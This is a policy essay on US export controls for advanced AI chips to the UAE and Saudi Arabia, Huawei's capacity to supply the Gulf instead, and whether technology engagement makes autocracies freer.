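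Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggested that Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips without licences while the rules were in doubt, but it also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed that a gap had existed. The guidance settles how BIS reads its rules, but it doesn't show how many exporters had read them differently.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

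On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. It gave its reasons in a Federal Register document, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024 and had supported the American campaign against Iran. It was also a trading hub with more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, and it had built its own export-control system. BIS already had an officer in the country to watch for diversion.

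On its own, the move would have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, because the requirement that BIS was enforcing did not apply to countries in A:5. BIS prevented this by writing an exception for the UAE. Exporters still need a licence to send 3A090 or 4A090 items there unless the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all end users are on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740. STA is available in the UAE only for recipients on that list.

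| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | STA for other sensitive goods? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud, and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
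| All other companies, including other state-owned ones | No | No | May apply to join the list |

The government agencies have better terms than G42. Their approval has no end date, and they can also use STA to receive eligible military and space-related goods. The supplement sets no chip quota for anyone on the list and includes no reporting conditions like those attached to the November 2025 licences.

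G42's entry is also narrower than the American companies' entries. BIS extended the American approvals to all subsidiaries, but under G42 it named only G42 Cloud, and it listed Core42 separately. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the Abu Dhabi campus, is not on the list. That may not matter if Khazna only provides the building and a listed company receives and uses the chips. If Khazna were the end user, it would apparently need a licence.

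Each shipment involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi state investment firm, still needs a licence because BIS did not add the firm to the list. However, BIS wrote that it intends to review applications involving MGX favourably.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which usually have a say on licences, have no named role. BIS is supposed to consider a company's track record and its ability to comply with export law. Once a company is on the list, it can receive any number of qualifying shipments, so a single decision could matter more than dozens of licences.

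In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, they must apply again to keep their status. (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give 10 April, but the Federal Register text has 6 April.) As Morgan Lewis points out, BIS never defined becoming a US company. It might mean registering in Delaware, moving the headquarters, or selling a majority of the shares to Americans, and each would leave Sheikh Tahnoun with a different amount of control.

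The binding text is stricter in that a note in the supplement automatically ends both companies' authorisation on 6 April unless BIS issues a further notice. The note doesn't mention becoming American, so on that wording G42 could complete the change and still lose its status if BIS did nothing. The note is probably meant to keep the final decision with BIS.

G42 seems to have started changing its ownership. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in July that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors. That would fall well short of the majority American ownership that Emirati officials have reportedly promised.

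Several early accounts suggested that this access was unlimited. Just Security described "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, and wrote that state-backed companies like G42 could now buy millions of chips. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, reported that G42 would buy the most advanced processors "senza limiti" (without limits), though it also mentioned the nine-month deadline. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), from Reuters, stayed closer to the rule, saying that only the government and approved companies qualified for licence-free treatment.

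Lawyers objected to the broader descriptions. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* argues that BIS widened access to exceptions but did not remove licence requirements, contrary to many press reports. Morgan Lewis goes further, writing that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE". Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, one of the two companies with most to gain, also complained of "inaccurate" commentary and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

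The lawyers are right about the country as a whole, because the July rule did nothing to help ordinary Emirati companies buy chips. But Just Security's description is fairly accurate on quantity for G42 and the American cloud companies, which are the buyers behind the largest projects. The rule lets a few powerful organisations buy chips without a quota, though it sets a deadline for two of them.

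BIS estimated that the wider licence exceptions would save exporters about 50 applications a year and $950 in paperwork costs. The estimate covers the whole rule, with no separate figure for chips.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports of BIS adding a company to the list or removing one. But BIS amended the same part of the EAR in November under a wider rule, so exporters need to check the current text before relying on the July version.

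That wider rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for five countries where BIS saw a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also removed the special classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a developer copying a model to Abu Dhabi no longer faces the dedicated control that might have applied. The rule's main purpose was to control Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres, and that control affects even the buyers on the UAE list.

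### One shipment, five buyers

Suppose an American supplier has 1,000 Blackwell chips, installed in servers, ready to ship from the United States in December 2026. The servers are in the most tightly controlled class no matter who buys them.

**G42** can receive them without a licence. The UAE requirement still exists, but G42 is on the list, so the supplier only has to confirm that every end user is also listed and that the supplier knows of no forbidden use. Renting to a Chinese company could be a forbidden use. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. That is the power of about 760 H100s, or fewer Blackwell chips. This rule applies even though G42 is listed, because BIS put the new control in part 744, which listing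 does not override.

G42 also cannot avoid the control by finding a Chinese customer after the chips arrive, because G42, or whoever operates the data centre, would then need the licence. An operator that was already renting out that much power before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. For listed companies, the November rule thus replaced the limits on Chinese remote use that had lapsed with their licences in July.

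**An Emirati firm that is not on the list** needs a licence for the same servers, even if the firm is state-owned. It could ask BIS to add it to the list, and would have a decision within 30 days if the Commerce Department kept to its timetable. Renting computing power from G42 might be quicker. BIS has held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not itself an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November rule narrowed that position for Chinese customers but left it largely intact for others. The Emirati firm could therefore use chips it was not allowed to import, unless G42 had bought them on its behalf in a way that made the firm an end user.

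**Humain** did not benefit from the July rule, which did not cover Saudi Arabia, so its supplier needs a licence. The supplier may already have one, because the November 2025 approval covers up to 35,000 chips. If enough of that allowance is left, the supplier can ship the servers under the existing security and reporting conditions. For any chips beyond the allowance, it must apply again. The American government can therefore still delay or block Humain's growth, a power it has largely given up over G42 until at least April.

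**An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi** needs no licence if it is one of the eight on the list or a subsidiary of one. An American company that BIS hasn't listed would have to apply for one. Microsoft could ship the servers to its own Emirati data centre and use STA for some of the equipment around them, such as thermal cameras for guarding the site. Its approval has no expiry date, but its place on the UAE list would not cover shipping the same servers to Riyadh.

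**The Emirati subsidiary of a Chinese firm** needs a licence because of its parent. It would need one in any country outside the United States, so the UAE's promotion to A:5 makes no difference. The supplier therefore has to find out who ultimately owns the buyer. If the subsidiary rents computing power instead, the November threshold applies to the data centre serving it, and that control requires no licence below 12 million TPP. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

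On paper, exporters no longer need a licence to supply the Emirati army, but they still need one to supply a private Emirati hospital chain with its own advanced servers. The difference depends on whether BIS trusts the recipient to keep the chips secure, not on whether the recipient is likely to use them on the public.

### The American AI Exports Program

The EAR determine what companies may export, and the American AI Exports Program is meant to help them export it. Trump created the program by Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, the same day as the AI Action Plan. The order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages combining chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as healthcare or education. Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to and the federal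 help it wants. Packages the government selects can receive diplomatic support and access to tools such as loans and loan guarantees.

A package selected for the programme still needs any required export licence, because the order requires every package to comply with export controls and policies on end users. A package for Saudi Arabia would need a chip licence from BIS, while one for a listed company in the UAE would not. BIS based the July rule on the 2025 technology agreement between the US and UAE governments and on their military and commercial ties, and did not cite the programme.

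Progress since then is harder to establish. In July 2026, a year after the order, Morgan Lewis discussed the programme and described the UAE rule as part of the administration's broader effort to promote American AI exports, but it named no package that the government had selected for the Gulf. The large Emirati and Saudi deals predate the order or rest on separate agreements, so they are not evidence that the programme works.

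### Democracy as a criterion

None of these rules requires the buyer's government to be democratic. The 2018 Act comes closest, because its statement of policy lists protecting human rights and promoting democracy among the foreign-policy purposes of export controls. An official could cite those purposes to refuse a licence.

All 18 allies in the Diffusion Rule's top tier were democracies, but being a democracy did not secure a place there, since Poland, Switzerland and India were in the middle tier with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that one of BIS's stated aims was to prevent the use of advanced AI for human rights abuses. The criteria for validated end users also required a credible plan for, or record of, "respecting human rights". That wording was still in the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile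 in August 2026, although BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The requirement applied to a company's conduct, so a company could in theory meet it in a country without elections.

The publicly known conditions on the November 2025 approvals concern security and reporting. The May 2026 guidance depends on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. For the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's military cooperation, investment and export controls, and didn't mention how the country is governed. Group A:5 already included Turkey, which Freedom House has rated Not Free for years, so membership wasn't limited to democracies. Officials can consider human rights when they review an individual licence, but a listed buyer no longer has to go through that review.

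American export law therefore gives some support to one of the four meanings of "democratic AI", the strengthening of an alliance, but little to the claim that the technology restrains the state. Emirati ministries can receive advanced chips without a licence or any promise about how they will treat the people they govern. Attaching such a promise to the exports would require adding it to the contracts or the law.

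## Would China supply the Gulf if the United States did not?

The word "alternative" implies that China would supply the Gulf if the United States refused to. Chinese companies already sell telecoms equipment, cloud services, surveillance cameras and AI models there. But the evidence from 2026 suggests that China would not supply advanced chips, because Huawei, the Chinese company best placed to replace Nvidia, cannot make enough to meet demand in China.

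### The backfill argument

David Sacks made the standard argument in May 2025, a week after Trump's visit to the Gulf. He said in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East* that rejecting the Gulf states would "drive them into the arms of China" and create a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He thought China would have loved to make the same deals and that Trump had got there first.

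The argument that China would supply the Gulf instead holds only if Chinese chipmakers have enough good chips left after serving their own market, and if Gulf buyers will take them. A few thousand Huawei chips in Riyadh would give China a foothold, but they wouldn't replace a 1-gigawatt data centre. If the United States refused to supply the Gulf, the region would still have far less computing power than it wants.

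### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. The gap in computing power is much wider, because the newest Ascend, the 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent if every uncertainty in Epoch's estimate were resolved in Huawei's favour.

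Other figures are hard to compare because they count different things. According to Bloomberg's sources in *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, carried by Gulf News, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the 910C contains two, so 1.6 million dies could mean as few as 800,000 finished chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep strict controls on China, deliberately chose a high figure of 2 million chips for 2026 and still put Huawei at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

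Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. The Council assumed 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, which it called double the highest public estimate, and Epoch now gives the same number for that year. The public estimates that shaped the 2025 debate are therefore a poor guide to what Huawei can do today, and defenders of the Gulf deals can reasonably expect it to exceed forecasts again. But a twofold error would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, because the gap is about 25-fold.

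The main obstacle is now memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign HBM before the United States tightened its controls in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Ascends will use Chinese-made HBM, and another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, correctly forecast in 2025 that processor manufacturing would stop being the tightest limit.

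Huawei would also struggle to fill a large order quickly. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. If the United States stopped supplying chips to the Gulf tomorrow, the first Chinese replacements would have to come from deliveries meant for other customers.

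### What the Gulf projects would take

On paper, one B300, Nvidia's current top Blackwell chip, matches the performance of 6.75 Huawei Ascend 950s and about 3.4 H100s. Applying these ratios to the Gulf projects gives the share of Huawei's 2026 output that each would use.

| Gulf requirement | Blackwell chips | Equivalent share of Huawei's 2026 computing power |
|---|---|---|
| One November 2025 licence (G42 or Humain) | 35,000 | 13% |
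| Both licences | 70,000 | 27% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 320,000–350,000 | 1.2–1.3 times the year's output |
| Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW | 1.6–1.75 million | 6–7 times the year's output |

The comparison somewhat understates what China could supply, since nobody plans to fill the Abu Dhabi campus in one year and other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Cambricon, also make AI chips. It also understates American supply, because Nvidia is not the only American supplier. *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (Axios, 2025) reports that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain in May 2025. Even with these adjustments, Chinese suppliers could not easily provide chips for a gigawatt of computing power.

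How well Huawei's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's depends on the task. When a finished model answers users' questions, its performance often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. At the $20,000 Epoch assumes for the better version of the Ascend 950, the chip offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A ministry that wanted a chatbot could probably manage with Ascends. Training a leading model on them is much harder. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in a system due in late 2026, but it has not published the figures outsiders need to judge how well such a system performs.

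### What Huawei has exported

Huawei's own account undercuts the idea of a large surplus. After the company's annual conference in September 2026, senior executive Eric Xu told journalists that Huawei could not make enough of its big Ascend 950 systems to meet demand in China and had no plan to export them on a large scale. He said that some countries wanted them and that Huawei had run tests and supplied small quantities. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (Kuai Keji) reported his remarks in *华为徐直军：昇腾950超节点国内都不够用 没计划全面出海* (2026). A company might play down its exports to avoid American attention, but Xu's explanation fits the production estimates.

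There is little earlier evidence from the Gulf. In July 2025 Huawei was offering customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand its older 910B chip in the low thousands, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). By then the two Gulf states had struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East* named an Abu Dhabi university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, among the potential buyers and described interest as limited. GuruFocus' *Huawei's AI Chip Play* reported that the Saudi data authority was further along, in advanced talks. No Huawei deal had closed. But these buyers expected to get Nvidia chips, and their limited interest doesn't show what they would have done without that prospect, so the episode is better evidence about Chinese supply than about the buyers' willingness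 to use it.

The most cited example of backfill is a Malaysian announcement that the government backed away from within days. In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said Malaysia would be the first country outside China to deploy Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them by 2026. Sacks acknowledged on X that this was not many chips but took it as a sign of things to come. Fortune (2025) then reported that Malaysia was playing down its involvement. Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei, and Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

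Huawei has become more active abroad since then. In June 2026 its cloud business was considering Ascend chips for Latin America, according to the South China Morning Post (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). On 30 November it opened its Ascend 950 computing service to customers outside China, TechNode reported (2026, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*). Renting complicates the backfill argument, because a Gulf company could use Chinese chips without China exporting any.

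So far the quantities look small. In November Huawei and several Chinese partners opened a 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) data centre on China's southern coast to serve foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Epoch's assumed price, the whole sum would buy 7,500 chips, equivalent to about 1,100 B300s, or 3 per cent of what one Gulf company may buy under its November 2025 licence. The data rules that kept some Middle Eastern governments off OpenAI's and Anthropic's foreign servers could also prevent them from using a data centre in China.

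Every Ascend chip China sold to the Gulf would also leave one fewer for use in China. The newsletter ChinaTalk made this point against Sacks, arguing that China has an acute chip shortage and physically cannot make more. On that view, a Chinese sale to Riyadh would slow China's own AI companies, which is already a goal of American policy.

Beijing might still choose to supply the Gulf for the sake of influence. If it sent 5 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, about 75,000 chips, the shipment would be many times larger than any Ascend export reported so far. It would be equivalent to about 13,000 B300s, less than a fifth of what the two November 2025 licences allow. That might be enough to run government services and a national chatbot, but it would supply about 4 per cent of Stargate UAE.

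### Chinese technology already in the Gulf

AI systems need more than chips, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecoms networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, according to *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) in the Indian magazine The Week. Some Gulf AI companies have since turned to American partners, but the magazine considers this shift fragile because the Chinese infrastructure is still running.

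Some Chinese technology in the Gulf serves governments directly. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* found that TAMM, the platform Abu Dhabi's residents use for government services, ran on Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government with a big-data project. Cameras made by Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance company, line streets in Dubai.

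Fast Company (2025) called these ties a "glaring problem" with Sacks's warning, because the future danger he described had largely happened already. The history does support him on one point. Gulf governments have bought Chinese technology for sensitive public work, so distrust of Chinese suppliers probably wouldn't stop them from buying Chinese chips if China had any to spare. But the history also shows that American chips do not displace the Chinese equipment around them. A government can send camera footage over a Huawei network to a data centre full of Nvidia chips without having to replace the cameras.

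The United States can make such changes a condition of a deal. Lawfare proposed that it require Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services with American ones, but called a complete break with Chinese AI unrealistic. Where this works, the United States gains influence because the buyer wants more chips and must meet the condition to get them. This argument depends on bargaining power, so it can hold even if China has no chips to offer.

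### A Chinese model for a buyer of American chips

Humain, a Saudi company that holds one of the two large American chip licences, offers the clearest evidence that hardware and models are separate choices. On 3 September 2026 it announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. According to the company's announcement, carried by GDN Online, the model has 428 billion parameters (weights) and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens (fragments of text) of Arabic material. Humain reported that the model had the highest average score among the leading models it tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. Middle East AI News added that Humain planned to publish the weights after more safety work.

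The base model, MiniMax-M3, is open-weight, meaning free to download, and can run on American chips. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026) offers the model for trial on Nvidia's developer service. Serving a model this large to many users takes a great deal of computing power, so Humain's Nvidia chips could increase the use of a Chinese model in the Arab world. That might satisfy Sacks, but not OpenAI, whose rules do not cover a MiniMax model.

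Chinese commentators also noticed the change. The analyst Chen Jing told the state-run Global Times that Chinese companies used to sell finished products such as chatbots, but MiniMax had now provided the foundation for another country's own model (Liu, 2026, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*). Global Times has an interest in celebrating this, but Chen's description is accurate. The arrangement also limits China's power over the buyer, because MiniMax cannot switch off a copy of its model on Saudi servers.

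Countries other than China and the United States also supply models. In August 2026 Mistral (2026), the French developer, announced a collaboration with Humain worth hundreds of millions of euros, covering models for cybersecurity, voice and Arabic. Mistral will also consider using Humain's data centres. A month earlier Humain had agreed to build Arabic models with the Canadian company Cohere, which will get computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2027, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*. France and Canada are democracies, so if a democratic origin is enough to make a product democratic, Saudi Arabia had democratic alternatives to Chinese models without OpenAI.

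### How the Gulf states describe their choices

Emirati officials reject the idea that they are playing the two powers off against each other. Interconnected, a newsletter whose writer served in the Obama administration, reports on a week of meetings with decision-makers in the country's AI institutions. They repeatedly said that the UAE does not want to be seen as a neutral "Switzerland" and has chosen the American side. Some organisations had asked their engineers not to use Chinese open-weight models, which surprised the writer. Others described the country's data centres as the "51st state" of American AI capacity.

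The account needs some caution because the UAE embassy paid for the trip, as the writer disclosed. The officials spoke on condition of anonymity, and their audience was a delegation from Washington think tanks. Another visitor that winter wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) that he was "under no illusions" about why the embassy's guests included a supporter of chip controls on China. Emirati companies have a particular reason to reassure such people, because G42 once owned shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and allegedly passed technology to Huawei.

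Still, the officials' claims were fairly specific, and some were not flattering. They expected to keep removing Chinese technology from critical infrastructure and AI data centres so that they could buy better Western equipment. Less sensitive Chinese products, such as the street cameras, would stay. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and Interconnected called the approach pragmatic, because a country that both powers want on their side loses influence if either can take its support for granted. If the UAE is giving up Chinese models to secure American chips, the sales have changed its behaviour, though they have not ended its dealings with China.

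Saudi Arabia hedges more openly. Humain's partners now include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and xAI from the United States, MiniMax from China, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) took the MiniMax deal as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. Humain and Mistral justify their collaboration as "sovereign AI", in which customers decide where data and models are kept and can adapt the models without depending on an outside platform. A buyer who wants this has good reason to choose the best available product for each layer of the AI stack and avoid relying on one country for all of them.

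### The premise today and around 2030

Whether China would replace the United States depends on the layer. The entries for 2030 are judgements, and the one for chips is the least certain.

| Layer | Could China supply the Gulf now? | Around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Thousands, or tens of thousands at real cost to its own companies | Possibly at large scale, with older technology |
| Rented computing power | Yes, in small amounts | Depends on the same supply of chips |
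| Telecoms and cloud services | Already does | Likely to continue where Washington does not demand removal |
| City surveillance | Already does | Likely to continue |
| Open-weight models | Already does | Likely, alongside American, French and Canadian rivals |

Epoch's projections offer little support for Sacks's argument about chips over the next two years or so. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100 equivalents, barely more than in 2026, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million. Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output, but even in an implausibly large case that Epoch tested, in which Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output reached only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

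Backfill becomes more credible by 2030. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. The whole Abu Dhabi campus, if equipped with today's Blackwells, would need the equivalent of 5.4 to 5.9 million, or 30 to 49 per cent of that output. China's own demand will presumably have grown too, so Huawei might still have little to export. But its chips would be good enough for many buyers. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028, and Epoch expects it to come close to the B200, which Nvidia launched in 2024.

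A defender of the sales could use this timetable to argue for selling now. Gulf engineers who spend the next four years writing software for Nvidia chips would find it hard to move to Huawei's less mature tools, so early sales might keep China out later. This is a better argument than the claim that Huawei is ready to fill the Abu Dhabi campus today. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) makes a related case when it describes the two countries as trusted hubs in an American-led system. But the argument is about holding a future market. Until then, most of the computing power would add to what the Gulf could otherwise have had, so the exporters cannot excuse what a government does with it by saying that China would have supplied the same amount.

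## Does engagement make the partner freer, or does the product adapt to the partner?

If China could not have supplied most of the Gulf's new computing power, the exporters need another reason to think that supplying it will do good. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave one to WIRED in October 2025. He argued that partnership can help a non-democratic government become more liberal, and described engaging with such governments, rather than containing them, as a bet. He conceded that the bet has worked in some cases and failed in others.

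Kwon predicts that the buyer will become freer, which is a bolder claim than saying that an American product is less open to abuse than a Chinese one. Trade might make people richer and readier to demand rights. Contact with foreigners might bring in information that the state would rather keep out. The seller might also make political reform a condition of the deal, but OpenAI asked for none when it launched OpenAI for Countries, so Kwon's prediction depends mostly on wealth and information.

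### The precedent of China and the World Trade Organization

American politicians made a similar bet on China. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton asked Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations ahead of its entry into the World Trade Organization. He said China, by joining, was agreeing to import "one of democracy's most cherished values", economic freedom. He argued that lower tariffs would shrink the state-owned companies that gave millions of people their jobs and homes, and that as people came to depend less on the state, they would want more say in how it was run. He also compared censoring the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall", and expected cheap internet access to spread ideas that Beijing could not stop.

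Like Kwon, Clinton hedged, saying that WTO membership would not guarantee political reform but would make China face the choice sooner and strengthen the case for choosing reform. He also had commercial reasons for the deal, since China was opening its market far more than the United States was.

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and the economic half of the forecast came true. Income per person rose from about $1,000 that year to more than $12,000 in 2021, and the number of internet users grew from about 34 million to over a billion. Many Chinese people gained the freedom to choose their work, buy a home and travel abroad.

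The political half did not come true. China's government built the most extensive internet censorship system in the world, detained or questioned about 300 rights lawyers and activists in a campaign that began in 2015, and abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. The country's score in Freedom House's index fell from 15 out of 100 in the 2017 edition to 9 in the current edition.

In *Red Capitalists in China* (2003), the American political scientist Bruce Dickson used surveys of entrepreneurs and local officials to study the Communist Party's ties to business. He found that the party was recruiting successful business owners, and that they showed little interest in challenging a government that had helped them get rich. Many of the wealthiest still needed the state's permits, loans and protection, although Clinton had expected private wealth to make people independent of the state.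 Gulf business owners are in much the same position, and Gulf states own or control the region's leading AI companies.

China's precedent shows that a government can allow decades of trade, foreign investment and new communications technology without giving up political control. It doesn't prove that engagement made China less free. The 2000s brought a livelier press and more lawyers willing to take rights cases, and the sharpest reversal came after Xi Jinping took power in 2012. A different leader might have continued the loosening. Nobody can know how China would have developed outside the WTO, and it might have been poorer and just as repressive.

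### Trade, wealth and information

Researchers have tested the general claim across many countries, not only in China. Rich countries are more often democracies, but some older feature, such as their institutions, could have made them both rich and democratic. To account for this, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared each country with its own past in *Income and Democracy* (2008), and they no longer found that a rise in income led to more democracy.

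The evidence on trade is more favourable. *The Impact of International Trade on Democracy* (2008), by J. Ernesto López-Córdova and Christopher Meissner, found in data from 1870 to 2000 that openness to trade generally made countries more democratic, except for oil producers and other commodity exporters. To separate the effect of trade on politics from the effect of politics on trade, the study used countries' distance from their trading partners, which influences how much they trade but does not depend on who governs them.

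That exception covers both Gulf buyers. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), attributed part of the pattern to how oil funds government. A state with oil revenue can keep taxes low and spend generously, which weakens the demand for representation. It can also afford a large security apparatus. Data centres might continue this pattern. Abu Dhabi would turn cheap energy into computing power and sell it through companies close to the ruling family, so the state would earn the income without taxing its people. If AI creates many private firms and skilled jobs instead, the effect could be different.

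Research on information gives Kwon better support, because it shows that uncensored news can change people's minds in an autocracy if they have a reason to look for it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) describes an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang gave some of the students free software for getting round China's internet controls. Access alone had little effect, because nearly half of those students never used the software and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. Chen and Yang then used quizzes with rewards to encourage some of the students to visit foreign news sites. Those students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and they became more critical of the government.

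A chatbot might partly solve that problem. People who use ChatGPT for homework or visa forms already have it open when a political question occurs to them, whereas the Beijing students had to seek out an unfamiliar newspaper. This is probably the best argument for Kwon's position, but it applies only if the chatbot answers such questions freely.

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found a similar condition in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They matched the spread of mobile internet in 116 countries with surveys from 2008 to 2017. On average, approval of the government fell where mobile internet arrived, partly because people learned more about corruption. The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet.

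### Where engagement seems to have worked

South Korea and Taiwan are the strongest cases for engagement. Both were dictatorships that traded heavily with the United States and depended on it for their security. In 1987 mass protests forced South Korea's military rulers to accept direct presidential elections. Taiwan's government lifted martial law the same year, and voters directly elected a president for the first time in 1996.

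American ties helped South Korea become a democracy, but so did rapid industrial growth, better education and opposition movements whose members went to prison. Washington also combined trade with political pressure. During the 1987 protests, the Reagan administration warned South Korea's president not to use the army against the demonstrators. Such pressure works best when the weaker partner needs the relationship more, but the UAE has other partners, a great deal of money and a stake in American AI companies.

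Political conditions had a clearer effect in the European Union's dealings with Slovakia. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks because of the prime minister's treatment of his opponents. The opposition took power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined in 2004. The EU had openly withheld a large reward, and Slovak voters could remove their government. The American chip deals for the UAE have no such political condition, and Emirati voters cannot remove their government.

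Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), compared 35 governments that held contested but unfair elections. Those with extensive ties to the West through trade, education, migration and civil society usually became democracies. The finding supports engagement, but these countries already had opposition parties that could win fairer elections, and neither Gulf buyer has such parties.

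The effect of engagement is hard to isolate in all these cases because democracies don't choose their partners at random. They tend to seek closer ties with governments that already look likely to reform, and those governments might have reformed anyway. Reform also attracts investment, so observers may later mistake investment that resulted from reform for its cause.

### Emirati and Saudi freedom since 2025

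Freedom House gave the UAE 18 points and Saudi Arabia 9 for 2025, the same scores as for 2024, before the AI deals. It has not yet published its ratings for 2026, and the first buildings of Stargate UAE are only now entering service, so it is too early to tell from these scores whether the deals will make either country freer.

Kwon could reasonably answer that political change takes longer than 18 months. South Korea and Taiwan had been American partners for more than three decades before they democratised. But American engagement with the Gulf also began long before 2025. An American oil company won its first Saudi concession in 1933, and American universities, banks and cloud companies have worked in the region for years.

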